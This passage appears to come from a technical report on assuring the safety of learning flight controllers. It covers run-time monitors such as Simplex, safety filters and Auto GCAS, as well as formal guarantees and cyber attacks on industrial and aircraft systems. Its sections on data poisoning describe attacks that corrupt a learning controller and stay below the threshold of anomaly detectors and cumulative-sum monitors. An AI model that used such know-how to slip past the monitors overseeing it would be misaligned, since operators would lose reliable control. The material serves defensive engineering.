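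The accident began outside the control system. Managers had not required environmental tests of the wingtip experiment because they did not consider it critical to flight. Analysts would also have missed the hazard if their STPA diagram had contained only the pilot, controller and control surfaces. They have to include the power supply and anything else that draws power from it.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the accident and replaced the MH-96 with a later adaptive design that accounts for actuator limits. With the later design, the simulated aircraft recovered and completed the flight. They conclude that this design would have made every X-15 flight safe, which goes too far. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface, and their simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing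 rocking or the recovery from the spin. The simulation is good evidence that a better adaptation rule can handle a sudden loss of control power, but it did not test misleading instruments or a ground team that missed the warnings.

The accident shows that noise can corrupt adaptation, that too much gain can destroy an aircraft, and that a system can keep adapting when it should have stopped. It is not evidence about forgetting, learned objectives or shared updates, because the MH-96 contained no neural network and stored no past data. We also can't infer much from one loss in 65 flights about how often modern learning controllers would fail. Engineers did not abandon adaptive control after the accident. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the adaptive control planned for the Space Launch System, a large rocket, borrowed concepts from the X-15.

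### AMLAS-RL and its simulated vehicle

Writing requirements is harder for reinforcement learning, because developers usually cannot say in advance which action is safe in each situation. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing method, AMLAS, to this problem. AMLAS has six stages: safety scoping, safety requirements, data management, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers produce evidence and an argument that the component is safe enough, and a failure can send them back to an earlier stage.

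The adapted version, AMLAS-RL, changes the data stage most. The controller creates its own data as it acts, usually in a simulator, so there is no fixed dataset to inspect. Developers instead write plans for training and internal testing, and must show that the simulator matches the real dynamics and covers the operating domain. An independent team writes a separate verification plan, which the developers cannot see while they build the controller.

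AMLAS-RL also covers sequences of actions, because an action that looks harmless by itself may be part of a dangerous pattern. Testers have to check more than the reward. Imrie and colleagues imagine a delivery vehicle that earns a high reward by always driving in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load.

They demonstrate the method on a simulated vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle:

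| Measure | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Collided | No more than 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but missed two of its three targets when it started near the obstacle, a weakness that the developers' random trials had not revealed. This is a good reason to have an independent team look for difficult cases.

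The passes are less convincing than they look. With 1,000 trials, a measured success rate of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 63%. The requirement also limits the vehicle to 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and many missions could have exceeded that limit even though the average was 15.9.

The paper also contains a small example of a badly specified objective. It assigns one code to a collision and another to reaching the goal, but swaps them in the formal requirements, which as written call for a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results match the intended meaning, so this is probably only an error in the text, but the same error in working software could get a dangerous vehicle approved.

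The demonstration stops at verification. Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to the data stage, describe deployment only in outline and leave tests on a physical robot to future work. Their vehicle does not learn in service. Verifiers could not test the example aircraft's final model in advance, so they would have to examine the starting model, the learning rule and its limits together.

### Hazards that the literature seldom mentions

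A team looking for hazards will probably search the published literature too, but its coverage is uneven. Lindhout and Reniers collected 190 sources on cyber-physical systems in industry and healthcare, in searches between March and July 2022. They extracted 864 passages that each raised a safety or security issue and sorted them into groups. Three groups that matter a great deal for a controller that keeps changing were among the smallest:

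| Group | Passages | Share of 864 |
|---|---|---|
| Change management | 21 | 2.4% |
| Emergencies | 9 | 1.0% |
| Management review | 21 | 2.4% |

Even these numbers may be too high. In the management review group, 19 of the 21 passages concern decision making, and only two concern evaluation. Lindhout and Reniers also ran searches specifically on decision making, which added 25 sources and may have raised the number of decision-making passages.

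A hazard that is mentioned more often is not necessarily riskier. Privacy appears in 22 passages and emergencies in nine, but this does not mean that a loss of privacy is more than twice as dangerous as an emergency in a chemical plant. Writers may return to a topic because it is new, easy to study or popular with funders. Lindhout and Reniers call the counts a rough first indication of importance.

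The counts are more useful as a warning against copying hazard lists from the literature. Such a list might easily leave out replacing a sensor, which can invalidate a model's training data even though nobody has changed the model. The makers of the example aircraft should add maintenance crews to their STPA drawing and ask what happens when a mechanic fits a slightly different sensor the day before a flight.

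## Keeping the controller within safe limits during operation

Even a thorough hazard analysis will miss some of the ways learning can go wrong, and nobody can test a model that the example aircraft creates in the second after damage. The aircraft therefore needs protection during flight. Engineers call this run time assurance. A simpler part of the system, which does not learn, checks the learned controller's commands and overrules the unsafe ones.

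This approach suits a controller that keeps changing. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that the protection works the same way whatever the controller proposes, so engineers do not have to verify it again after each change. The researchers still expect some evidence that the controller itself is safe. The protection also relies on a model of the aircraft, which may become inaccurate because damage changes the aircraft as well as the controller.

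### Simplex

The best-known design, Simplex, has a learned controller, a runtime monitor, a switching rule and a fallback controller. The fallback controller is simpler and usually flies less well, but engineers have verified it separately. In each control cycle:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the aircraft safe from that state.
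4. If it could, the switching rule sends the proposed command to the actuators. If not, it sends the fallback controller's command instead.

Suppose the aircraft is in a state from which the fallback controller can keep it safe. The monitor allows a command from the learned controller only if it predicts that the command will lead to another such state. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately, while it can still keep the aircraft safe. The aircraft therefore never enters a state that the fallback cannot handle, however bad the learned controller's commands are. This argument holds only if the monitor's predictions are right.

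A state can be harmless now and still be unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor has to intervene earlier, at the last point where braking would work.

Engineers can calculate the safe states in advance, which leaves the onboard computer little to do. For complex systems this calculation is often impossible or finds only a small part of the safe states. In the second case, the fallback controller takes over more often than necessary. The monitor can instead simulate, during operation, how the system would behave over the next few seconds under the fallback controller. The simulation must end in a state that the system can maintain indefinitely, such as a stopped car, an aeroplane flying in circles or a spacecraft in a safe orbit. The further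 ahead the monitor simulates, the more sensor noise and model errors distort the result.

The switching rule must also specify when the learned controller regains control. If this happens as soon as the danger passes, control may switch back and forth and wear out the actuators. Many designs therefore keep the fallback in control until the aircraft meets a separate condition, such as steady flight for ten seconds.

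Designers also have to make sure that an online learner updates from the command the actuators received, which may differ from the one it issued. Suppose it commands a control surface to move by 10 degrees, but the protection allows only 4. If the learner uses its original command instead, it will estimate that the surface has 40% of its normal effect, which looks just like damage.

### Limits on actuator authority

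A simpler safeguard limits how far the learned controller can move an actuator:

command sent = the proposed command, but never above the upper limit or below the lower one

Designers can also limit how fast the command changes. In the example aircraft, they might let the learned controller adjust a conventional controller's command by up to 20% of a control surface's travel. The conventional controller could then use the remaining travel to counteract a bad adjustment.

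Such limits are easy to verify because they require no prediction, but they do not guarantee safety. A small error can do great harm if it lasts long enough. If the learned controller accelerates the aircraft downwards at only 1 m/s² and nothing counteracts it, the aircraft loses 50 metres in ten seconds and is then descending at 10 m/s.

A tight limit can also stop the controller from saving a damaged aircraft. If countering a jammed control surface takes half of another surface's travel, a controller restricted to 20% of that travel will lose the aircraft even if it has learned the right response. The makers could use a tight limit in normal flight and a looser one after damage, but a false detection of damage would then give a faulty controller more authority.

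### Safety filters

Limits on authority are the same everywhere, while Simplex replaces the learned controller completely. A safety filter works between these two extremes. It leaves a safe command alone and changes an unsafe one as little as possible:

command sent = the safe command closest to the proposed one

To determine which commands are safe, engineers define a safety margin, *h*. It is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter allows only commands that satisfy the barrier condition:

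d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α × *h*

The margin may shrink no faster than α times what remains. If α is 0.5 per second and the margin is 40 metres, it may shrink by up to 20 metres per second. At 20 metres, it may shrink by only 10 metres per second, and at zero it must not shrink at all. A system that starts inside the safe region therefore stays there. A larger α lets the learned controller get closer to the edge before the filter acts, but the filter then has to act more abruptly.

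Hobbs and colleagues set out two requirements for this guarantee. Obeying the condition must keep the system inside the safe region, and from every state in that region, the actuators must be able to produce a command that obeys the condition. Damage can make the second requirement fail even if the filter's software has no faults.

### An altitude floor for the example aircraft

Suppose the example aircraft must stay above a minimum altitude, or floor. It is descending at 20 m/s, its controls take 0.5 seconds to respond, and it can then accelerate upwards at 5 m/s². These figures are illustrative. The height it needs to stop descending is:

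speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × upward acceleration)

= 20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

A Simplex monitor would switch to the fallback controller no later than 50 metres above the floor. A safety filter would start earlier and more gently. Its margin, *h*, is the aircraft's height above the floor minus the height it needs to stop descending. With α at 0.5 per second, the filter would require these accelerations from an aircraft descending at 20 m/s:

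| Height above the floor | Margin | Fastest the margin may shrink | Upward acceleration required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 40 m | 20 m/s | None |
| 70 m | 20 m | 10 m/s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 50 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 5 m/s² |

Now suppose damage halves the upward acceleration to 2.5 m/s². The height needed becomes:

20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 10 + 80 = 90 metres

If the monitor still uses the old figure, it switches to the fallback at 50 metres. The aircraft then passes through the floor at about 14 m/s and stops descending 40 metres below it. If the floor is less than 40 metres above the ground, the aircraft crashes. The filter does no better, because it does not yet require any upward acceleration at 90 metres, when the damaged aircraft already needs all it can produce.

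Simplex protects an aircraft from a controller that changes unpredictably. It does not protect against unpredictable changes in the aircraft itself, because these can make the monitor's model fail just when learning is needed.

If the makers always used 90 metres to allow for damage, the undamaged aircraft would pull up unnecessarily early. That distance would also be too short after worse damage. With a quarter of its normal acceleration, for example, the aircraft would need 170 metres.

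They could instead update the monitor with the learned controller's estimate of how well the controls work, but an error in that estimate would then affect both the controller and the monitor. To reduce this danger, they could let the estimate raise the required height immediately but allow only an independent measurement or an inspection after landing to lower it again. A bad estimate could then cause unnecessary climbs but could not weaken the original protection.

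Even a perfect estimate may come too late. If the aircraft is damaged 70 metres above the floor while descending at 20 m/s, it doesn't have enough height left to stop. Flying higher throughout would protect the aircraft more than better learning could.

### Choosing what to fall back on

A monitor is useful only if the system has something better to do when the learned controller fails. The decision depends on what is available:

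| What is available | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A safe state that the system can reach in time | Enter it and stay there | A Mars rover stops and waits for instructions |
| No safe state, but a verified fallback controller | Switch to the fallback controller | An undamaged aeroplane flies to a runway under conventional control |
| Neither | Limit the consequences of failure, or do not deploy the system | An aeroplane suffers damage that its fallback controller cannot handle |

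Whether a state is safe depends on where the system enters it. Stopping may be safe for a car on a quiet street, but in the fast lane of a motorway it could cause a pile-up. Engineers also have to verify a fallback controller for the conditions in which it will take over, because one that flies well in calm air may fail if the aircraft is already rolling.

The third case does not always rule out a system. A spacecraft landing on Mars cannot stop on the way down, but a crash would hurt nobody. The same design would be unacceptable for a vehicle landing beside a crowd.

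The example aircraft can move instantly from the second case to the third. While the aircraft is undamaged, a conventional controller can take over and fly it to a runway. After serious damage, that controller may no longer work, so the owners have to limit the consequences by using the parachute and choosing routes over open country. The parachute can fail too, so the owners can't treat its release as a safe state.

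The fallback controller could be very valuable in undamaged flight. If learning would cause 50 losses of control per million hours, but the monitor and fallback prevent nine out of ten, five remain, which just meets the aircraft's limit.

After damage, the same monitor could do harm. Suppose it mistakenly switches to the conventional controller in one case in ten. The chance of losing control after damage, 0.05 with learning and 0.5 without, becomes:

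0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095

Damage alone now causes 0.95 crashes per million flight hours, against a limit of one. The number of errors that learning is allowed to cause in undamaged flight falls from five per million hours to 0.5. The makers must therefore test for false alarms as carefully as for missed dangers, especially in damaged aircraft. They may also need a different switching rule after damage, which gives control to the fallback only if the fallback's predicted flight is better than the learned controller's.

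### Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighters

The US Air Force has used run time assurance for more than a decade. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to fly into the ground. Auto GCAS overrides a human pilot rather than a learned controller.

Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, explains in *Auto GCAS* that the system uses navigation data, the aircraft's known performance and a digital terrain map to continually predict the path the aircraft would take in a recovery manoeuvre. When that path would touch the terrain or a safety buffer around it, the system levels the wings and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground. On the F-16 the manoeuvre is always the same, so engineers could verify it in advance and pilots know what to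 expect.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how the developers decided when an automatic recovery should start. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at different angles and speeds and began to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that an alert pilot would act at least 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery could still clear the ground. They therefore count an automatic recovery as a nuisance only if it starts more than 1.5 seconds before that moment.

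The developers' first requirement was to do no harm, the second was not to interfere with the pilot, and the third was to prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off, which may help explain this order. The system will not act during landing or refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, when its nose is too high relative to the airflow, or when equipment the system relies on has failed. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery.

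In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft shouted three times for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control at about the third call, and the aircraft levelled off less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

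A pilot's loss of consciousness can leave even less time. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a fatal F-16 crash in April 2018 describes a display pilot who passed out in a steep dive about 3,500 feet above the ground. The aircraft was falling at about 640 feet per second and could not recover safely at that angle below 2,300 feet, so any rescue had to begin within about two seconds. The pilot began to move the controls again at about 400 feet. The board attributed the crash to the loss of consciousness, and its findings are not evidence of a fault in Auto GCAS.

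The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the collision avoidance system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. It estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths caused by flying into the ground, which account for three quarters of all F-16 deaths. The F-35 began using the system in 2019. In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. If those tests were representative, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about one recovery in 560.

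This is strong evidence that the system works when it acts. It is weaker evidence about missed dangers, because a list of saves leaves out the times when the system should have acted and didn't. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* also reports that when the system had saved four pilots, a test squadron was still testing fixes for problems found after it entered service.

Auto GCAS's most obvious weakness is its dependence on navigation data. If the navigation system gave a false attitude, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe checks that detect such failures and stop the system from acting, but this leaves the pilot without protection. Backup equipment can fail too. In December 2023 an F-16 crashed in bad weather off South Korea after its main and backup navigation systems both failed (Air & Space Forces Magazine,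 *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea*, 2024). Investigators blamed the navigation failure, not Auto GCAS. The pilot ejected safely, but a similar failure in an uncrewed aircraft over a town would endanger people on the ground.

The example aircraft could use a similar system while it is undamaged, but after damage it may not be able to level its wings or pull up as hard as the monitor predicts. Auto GCAS avoids a related problem by staying inactive and leaving the pilot in control when the aircraft is too slow or its nose is too high. DARPA, the US military's research agency, says a person also supervised the AI-controlled flights of modified F-16s in 2026. The example cargo aircraft cannot rely on a pilot or supervisor in the first second after damage.

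### Furrer's protective shell

Auto GCAS protects against one danger that its designers understood well. Furrer (2026), in *Cyber–Physical Systems*, proposes a "protective shell" against dangers that designers have not foreseen. He argues that some weaknesses will always remain after development, so a running system needs a last defence.

The shell has four parts. The first monitors sensors, actuators and internal variables. The second analyses this information for anomalies, using both programmed rules and a machine learning model of normal behaviour. The third plans a response, and the fourth carries it out. The response might be an emergency stop for a train, or a speed limit of 80 km/h for a car whose antiskid control has failed. Programmed rules can detect only faults that somebody anticipated, but Furrer expects learned models to detect many others.

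He also warns that the shell makes the system more complex, which creates new ways for it to fail and gives attackers new ways in. He considers intervention the riskiest phase, because an automatic decision can itself cause an accident. In the example aircraft, a false alarm could do so by making the monitor take control from the only controller that can fly the damaged aircraft.

An anomaly detector is especially likely to make this mistake because it responds to unusual behaviour, which may be safe. After damage, all of the aircraft's motion is unusual, so the detector will raise an alarm even if the learned controller is saving the aircraft. Its alarms could still prompt an investigation after landing, or serve as one of several reasons to switch controllers in undamaged flight.

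Furrer suggests that several detectors could vote to reduce errors, but detectors that share a faulty sensor may all give the same wrong answer, as the three Patriot sites did.

### Monitors that learn

Furrer says that many anomaly detectors keep learning during operation. His example is a system for avoiding collisions between ships that can overrule the crew. It trains in simulation and then continues to train at sea, which he expects to improve it continuously and consistently. This is a conceptual example, not an experiment, and his expectation is too optimistic, because a monitor that learns can forget, learn from bad data or become unstable, just like the controller it is supposed to protect against. Furrer also argues that critical applications must rely only on explainable and safety-certified algorithms, and it would be very hard to show that a network retraining itself at sea meets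 that standard.

A monitor that keeps learning what is normal from recent data can also miss a slow decline. Suppose it raises an alarm when vibration is 20% above its average over the last 100 hours. If a failing part makes the vibration grow by 1% every ten hours, the average rises too, and the vibration is never more than about 5% above that average. After 700 hours the vibration has doubled without an alarm. A fixed limit of 20% above the original level would have triggered an alarm in less than 200 hours.

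A learning monitor is safest on top of limits it cannot change, where it can add warnings but cannot remove the original protection. The makers should update it between flights, after a review, because changing it during an emergency gains little. Even then, if there is damage, the monitor's extra warnings should not automatically trigger a switch away from a learned controller.

### What engineers can now guarantee

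Mathematical proofs can establish that a monitor, filter or controller is safe, but only under certain assumptions. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, examined 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 on the control, verification and run time assurance of cyber-physical systems. They found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. The relationship between them is simple:

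the proof holds for the model + the assumptions hold in reality → the guarantee holds for the real system

The team labelled each assumption by topic. Slightly more than half of the labels concerned the system model, while only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Papers seldom stated their assumptions about neural networks, and many safety guarantees held only if the system started in certain states. The damaged aircraft most needs to recover from faults or operate in a degraded condition, but only about 4% of the guarantee labels concerned either.

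These figures measure what researchers wrote, not how often real systems fail, and the survey left out security and most work on timing. A reviewer can still draw a good list of questions from them. For the altitude floor, the makers should state the smallest upward acceleration, the longest delay and the largest altitude error that their proof allows, and the states in which the fallback controller can take over. They should also explain how the aircraft would detect that one of these assumptions had failed. A proof that covers every acceleration from 2.5 to 5 m/s² would be much more useful than one that covers only 5 m/s², but neither would cover an aircraft that had lost most of its tail.

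*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) describes what engineers can verify now and what remains a research goal. Existing tools can prove properties of neural networks of the size often used for control and perception. Researchers have also verified learned controllers, including one for emergency braking, together with a model of the machine they control. These proofs apply to specified inputs and to a particular model of the machine.

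They are harder to apply to an online learner, because a proof about one set of parameters may not hold after the next update. The makers of the example aircraft could avoid this problem by letting only a few parameters change and proving the controller safe for every permitted combination. For a large network that can change freely, they would have to rely mainly on the monitor and fallback.

Zheng and colleagues recommend Simplex for keeping a learned controller within safe limits, and they distinguish a controller's capability from its authority. A powerful learned controller may propose any action, but it keeps its authority only while the conditions for safe operation hold. They want the monitor to check the specific assumptions and limits on which the safety argument depends, whereas Furrer wants a separate anomaly detector. Checking those assumptions and limits is the better basis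 for taking control away from a learned controller, because it gives a reason to believe that the fallback will do better.

Some of the monitor's thresholds will have to come from tests. Engineers might find, for example, that the learned controller becomes unreliable when its prediction error passes a certain level. Zheng and colleagues stress that such a threshold rests on evidence, not a formal guarantee. A maker's claim that the monitor is "verified" may therefore cover its software but not the threshold at which it acts.

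Zheng and colleagues write mainly about foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as those that process language and images. They argue that these models should help build and run a cyber-physical system but should not control it directly. A foundation model could interpret a scene, suggest safety requirements or generate test scenarios, and separate tools would check the results wherever possible. Zheng and colleagues consider it a distant goal to prove that a general-purpose model is safe, partly because nobody can fully specify what it should do in every situation.

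Foundation models can still do plenty of useful work under this restriction. Once the example aircraft was flying steadily, a foundation model could suggest landing places, and a simpler program could reject any that were too close to houses or out of reach, much as engineers checked Claude's routes for the Perseverance rover. The foundation model should not move the control surfaces in the first second after the damage, when the aircraft would no longer match any verified model and so nothing on board could check whether the commands were safe.

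## Protecting the system from attack

The monitor and fallback controller that protect the example aircraft depend on sensor readings and installed software. An attacker who falsifies the readings or tampers with the software may defeat the learned controller and its protection at the same time.

To make a lasting change to a fixed controller, an attacker has to alter its software or settings. If the controller learns, the attacker can also change it by feeding it false data. Suppose one unit of movement of a control surface gives the example aircraft a turning acceleration of 2.0, but false readings suggest 1.2. An online learner may adopt 1.2, and its commands will then turn the aircraft 67% harder than they should until it relearns the true value.

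Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) proved in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* that, for a simple class of systems, an attacker can alter data so that any controller designed from them is unstable, even if the attacker has no model of the system.

### What operators can notice

On 29 December 2025 an attacker struck several parts of Poland's energy sector, including a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The attacker stopped the plant's controllers and locked them with a password, according to the *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026 by CERT Polska, the national response team. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. The operators began restoring the controllers from backups within about half an hour, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

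The plant's staff first blamed the maintenance contractors, and the attacker stayed in the network for more than two hours after the recovery began. But the operators could see that the turbine had stopped and restart it without knowing the cause. Nobody can intervene like this in the second after the example aircraft goes out of control.

In 2026 attackers also reached hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states (Greig, 2026, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*). Many of the devices should not have been on the internet, and some had no password. According to ASIS's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, water plant staff quickly isolated the affected systems and prevented major risks to public health.

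Operators can notice an attack only if their information is reliable. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint warning from seven US agencies, describes attacks on the industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. At one site, the attackers kept the program's normal functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The changes also disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so a system could become unsafe without its operators knowing. A mechanical gauge beside the machine would be harder to falsify than a screen.

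The controllers in these incidents ran programmed logic and did not learn. The incidents are good evidence that attackers can reach and alter physical controllers, but they don't show that anyone has corrupted one through its learning data.

### Safeguards for each threat

| Threat | Possible effect | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| False sensor signals | The controller responds to motion that never happened, and learns from it | Independent sensors, plausibility checks |
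| Corrupted learning data | A wrong model remains after the false data stop | Protected data, separated networks, one-way data export, limits on what can change |
| Tampered updates | An attacker replaces the controller, the learning rule or the monitor | Signed updates, a protected copy of the last approved model |
| Compromised suppliers | Harmful software or parts arrive looking genuine | Independent tests, restricted access for suppliers, physical limits that software cannot override |

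An attacker can sometimes deceive a sensor without entering the system, for instance by imitating the satellite signals an aircraft uses to navigate. Authenticating the sensor's messages does not help, because it proves only which sensor sent them. *Smart Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) recommends that autonomous vehicles combine different kinds of sensors to detect and correct discrepancies, and carry backups for critical functions such as braking.

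Three identical satellite receivers would protect the example aircraft if one broke, but the same false signal could make all three give the wrong position. Onboard gyroscopes and accelerometers measure the aircraft's motion without a radio signal. If the receivers show a sharp turn and the gyroscopes show none, the controller should not learn from the apparent turn.

A plausibility check compares a reading with what is physically possible. If the measured altitude jumps by 100 metres in a tenth of a second, the aircraft would have to be climbing at 1,000 metres per second, so the reading must be wrong. The check should use limits that still hold after damage, such as the largest acceleration the airframe could survive, rather than the limits of normal flight.

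### Corrupted learning data

Some learning data come from earlier flights or other aircraft, and an attacker may alter them long before a controller uses them. Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, proved that no detector can reliably find such changes from the data alone. The altered record of one machine can be identical to the unaltered record of a slightly different machine, so a detector that accepts the unaltered record must also accept the altered one.

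This remains true even if the defender knows that the attacker has altered only a few sensors' records. Extra sensors allow reliable detection only if engineers already know how the readings should relate. This is another reason to give the example aircraft a tested starting model, although damage makes that model less useful for checking new data.

Shinohara and colleagues propose a controller that starts by using only the part of its data that the attacker cannot change. Once it has enough fresh measurements, it reconstructs the unprotected records and then uses all the data. The method worked on a simulated pendulum, but it assumes that the fresh measurements are genuine. The example aircraft learns from measurements made in flight, so its makers have to protect the sensors as well as the stored data.

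The same paper proves that if an attacker may have altered all the records of a quantity, nobody can use such data to guarantee that the quantity will stay within a limit. If the makers rely on flight records to enforce the altitude floor, they should give the altitude records the strongest protection.

Sensor data may be false even when a detector raises no alarm. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) studies attacks that alter incoming sensor data without changing the score a detector uses to judge how unusual the data are. The makers should therefore limit the harm that undetected false data can do. Bounds on the few parameters that can change also help, because they stop false data from pushing the controller outside the range that engineers have examined. To protect the rest of the fleet, an aircraft should not share what it has learned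 until somebody has checked it on the ground.

### Tampered updates and compromised suppliers

A digital signature lets an aircraft check an update before installing it. The manufacturer computes the signature from the update's contents with a secret key, and any later change to the contents makes the check fail.

The Polish attack also affected at least 30 wind and solar farms, whose substations normally have no staff on site. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* reports that the attacker loaded corrupted built-in software onto controllers, which then restarted repeatedly. Some of the devices could check signatures, but nobody had switched the check on, and a flaw would have let an attacker bypass it anyway. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity. A reviewer of the example aircraft should therefore ask to see it reject an altered update, rather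 than accept a statement that it "supports signed updates".

A signature does not help if an intruder gets into the manufacturer's systems and has a harmful update signed. The owners can reduce this risk by requiring a second signature, which they give only after testing the update themselves. They should also keep a list of the software components in each aircraft, so that they know which aircraft to ground if a component turns out to be compromised. Suppliers' security practices matter too. After the Polish attack, US agencies advised operators to require suppliers to enforce changes of default passwords, according to *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*.

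No reviewer can sign the changes that the example aircraft makes to its own model in flight. Signatures can protect the learning rule and the limits on each parameter, but the new values depend on the sensor data.

The aircraft also needs a copy of its last approved model in memory that software cannot change during flight. The FBI and its partners advise operators to keep backups offline and to check them for malicious changes before restoring them. The aircraft can safely return to its approved model when it is undamaged, but doing so after damage would erase the only model that works.

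### Separated networks and physical limits

Separating networks limits how far an intruder can get. The attacker in Poland reached the heat plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that connected both sites to the grid operator. A configuration error allowed devices on that network to connect to each other. CERT Polska now advises owners to treat such networks as untrusted and allow only necessary connections.

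In October 2026, the US National Security Agency advised operators to assume that an intruder may already be inside and to continuously verify users, devices and communications, according to Executive Gov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

The example aircraft could send its flight data out through a one-way connection, so that nobody could use the data system to break into the aircraft. It would still need a separate link for the remote pilot. That link should accept only a short list of commands, such as a new landing place, and none of them should be able to change the model, its limits or the monitor.

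Physical limits keep working even if an intruder controls all the software. Some industrial controllers have a switch that prevents remote changes to their program. The FBI and its partners recommend using it, but only after checking the program, because the switch also locks in any changes an intruder has already made. On the example aircraft, a similar switch could block software installation whenever the wheels are off the ground. A mechanical stop could also limit how far a control surface moves, though after damage it would have the same drawback as a tight software limit.

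### Cumulative-sum detection

A detector that looks at each reading separately can miss a small error that persists. Cumulative-sum detection adds up the evidence instead. After each reading, the detector calculates:

new total = old total + deviation − allowance, or zero if the result is negative

The deviation is how far the reading is above its expected value, and the allowance covers ordinary noise. The detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A second total can track readings that are too low.

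Suppose the allowance is 0.5, the threshold is 5 and every reading is 1.5 too high. The total rises by 1 with each reading, so it equals the threshold at the fifth and passes it at the sixth. At 80 readings a second, six readings take 0.075 seconds. The method can also catch repeated spikes, like those that defeated the safeguard on the Qantas A330 in 2008. Two deviations of 4 with one normal reading between them would bring the total to 3.5, then 3.0, then 6.5.

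In *Cyber–Physical Systems*, Furrer suggests using cumulative sums to protect a data bus that links the electronics in many military aircraft, including the F-35. Messages on the bus follow a strict timetable, so changes in their timing may reveal an intruder. The system can then isolate the suspicious device, but a false alarm could isolate one that the aircraft needed. Like his ship example, this example is conceptual.

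A cumulative sum never detects a steady deviation at or below its allowance. A constant 0.4, for example, leaves the total at zero. An attacker who kept every deviation this small might still move the model a long way. If each update raised a parameter by 0.1%, the parameter would reach 2.7 times its original value after 1,000 updates, which take 12.5 seconds.

The aircraft must therefore also compare the current model with its protected, approved original. A limit of 20% on the total change would stop this drift at the 183rd update, after about 2.3 seconds. The comparison works well in undamaged flight, when the parameters should hardly change. After damage they have to change, perhaps by much more than 20%, so the makers need wider limits based on what damage can plausibly do. For example, losing part of a control surface can reduce the surface's effect, but is unlikely to double it at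 the same airspeed.

Damage and false readings can both produce a steady deviation, and a cumulative sum cannot distinguish between them. If independent sensors show the same change in the aircraft's motion, the controller should learn from their readings. If only one sensor shows the change, the controller should ignore that sensor and keep its model.

### What the agencies ask of operators

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, the joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC of December 2025, advises operators to consider first whether they need AI. For those that do, it gives advice on data, suppliers and operation.

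Operators should send data out of the network that runs the machinery without giving an AI system permanent access back into it. Their contracts should require suppliers to describe the AI in a product, list its software components and disclose any sign that it could take inappropriate actions. Operators should also control when AI features are on.

For systems in operation, voluntary guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC calls for logs of each AI component's inputs and outputs, a record of the system's known good state, and thresholds at which the system returns to control without AI. It also calls for incident plans that explain how to bypass or replace an AI system that fails or is attacked.

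The agencies also tell operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, since problems can escalate before anyone notices. The example aircraft can't follow this advice in the first second after damage, because manual control is impossible then and returning to conventional automation would lose half of the aircraft that are damaged. Its makers should record this as an exception, explain which automatic safeguards replace the person, and end the exception once the aircraft is flying steadily and a remote pilot can make decisions.

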